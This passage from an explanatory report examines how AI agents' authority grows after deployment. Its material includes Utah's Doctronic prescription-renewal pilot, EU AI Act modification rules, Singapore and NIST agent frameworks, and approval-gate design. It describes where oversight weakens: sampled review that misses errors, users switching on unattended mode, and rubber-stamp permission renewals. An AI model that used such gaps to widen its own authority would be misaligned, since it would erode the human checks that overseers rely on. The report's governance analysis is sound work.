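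In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot, and the state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a physician still approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That answer was reasonable in phase one, but it will not hold for any group that reaches phase two. Problems could also take longer to detect in phase three. If the system handled 1,000 renewals a month with a 1% error rate, a 5% sample would miss every error in about 60% of months.

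By October 2026, the wider program had also grown to include pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic's (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Nolla's system is allowed to diagnose and treat mild acne, which goes beyond renewing an existing prescription. Each company has its own agreement, so Doctronic's record doesn't automatically give the others authority. Doctronic's own term was due to end that month unless the state extended it. There seems to be no public report of a medication group reaching phase two.

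### What official rules cover

Few organizations have a regulator that approves each extension of an agent's authority. The closest thing to a general rule about growth after launch is the EU AI Act's concept of substantial modification. This is a change to an AI system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, takes on the provider's duties, including responsibility for a new assessment.

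Organizations that use a high-risk system must also follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

These rules depend more on a system's purpose than on its authority. The support-mailbox agent would probably not count as high-risk, even in month 8 when it can delete customer records in bulk. If the firm used it to screen job applications instead, it could come under the high-risk rules without gaining any permissions. Removing a human check from a system that is already high-risk could be a substantial modification, because human oversight is one of the requirements. The rules make an exception for planned changes, which is similar to the distinction between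 a staged rollout and permission creep.

Most of this doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment to the Act postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework recommends limiting an agent's tools and data in advance, choosing the points at which a person must approve its actions, and monitoring it after deployment. It also warns that people tend to trust an automated system too much because it has been reliable in the past. Similar reasoning is behind much permission creep, but the framework doesn't specify how much evidence is needed to extend an agent's authority.

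The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and its cybersecurity center has a project on the identity and authorization of software and AI agents. Such standards could help a service identify which agent is acting and on whose behalf. Zhang and Zhang note that their model would need to fit with these external notions of identity. Without an agreed way to tell that an agent has changed, a monitor cannot suspend a grant when the change happens.

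### Bypassed gates, blocked work and routine renewals

Strict rules can make people less safe if they respond by switching the rules off. Taneja and Weber cite a roadmap published by OpenClaw that describes users turning on unattended mode once prompts arrive faster than they can read them.

However, a rule can be strict about dangerous actions without constantly interrupting people. In the test with 53 packages, Taneja and Weber's software intervened 170 times, or about three times per package. Ordinary shell commands accounted for 145 of those interventions. Letting these commands run unattended would have removed 85% of the interruptions and kept all 25 that involved the most severe classes of action. The test covered one agent doing one kind of work, and some "ordinary" commands might be dangerous at another firm. Still, the result suggests that the number of interruptions depends heavily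 on how a firm treats its most common and least harmful actions.

Fixed ceilings block work the agent could do well. Doctronic left injectable drugs off its list for safety, including some diabetes drugs that its co-founder Matt Pavelle believes could benefit patients. Zhang and Zhang concede that a low ceiling interrupts useful work, that a high one offers little protection, and that they have no general method for choosing between them. A firm can always make a new grant with a higher ceiling, so some of the blocked work is only delayed. But if a manager raises the ceiling every time the agent reaches it, citing the agent's good record each time, the firm is again promoting the agent by record, and the new grants only add paperwork.

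Renewals could also become as automatic as the approval prompts they were meant to replace. If an agent has 20 permissions that each expire every month, someone has to make 240 decisions a year about that agent alone. People would probably stop reading the requests. They would also review one permission at a time, so a firm could renew everything on schedule and never assess the combination. Reviewing all 20 permissions together each quarter would require four decisions a year. The firm could set shorter terms only for the few permissions whose misuse it couldn't undo.

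Utah's rules also limit how often the state can renew a pilot. A pilot may run for up to 12 months at first, and the office may grant at most two 12-month extensions. Only the legislature or the agency that regulates the profession can change the underlying rule, so the office can't make a pilot permanent by repeatedly extending it.
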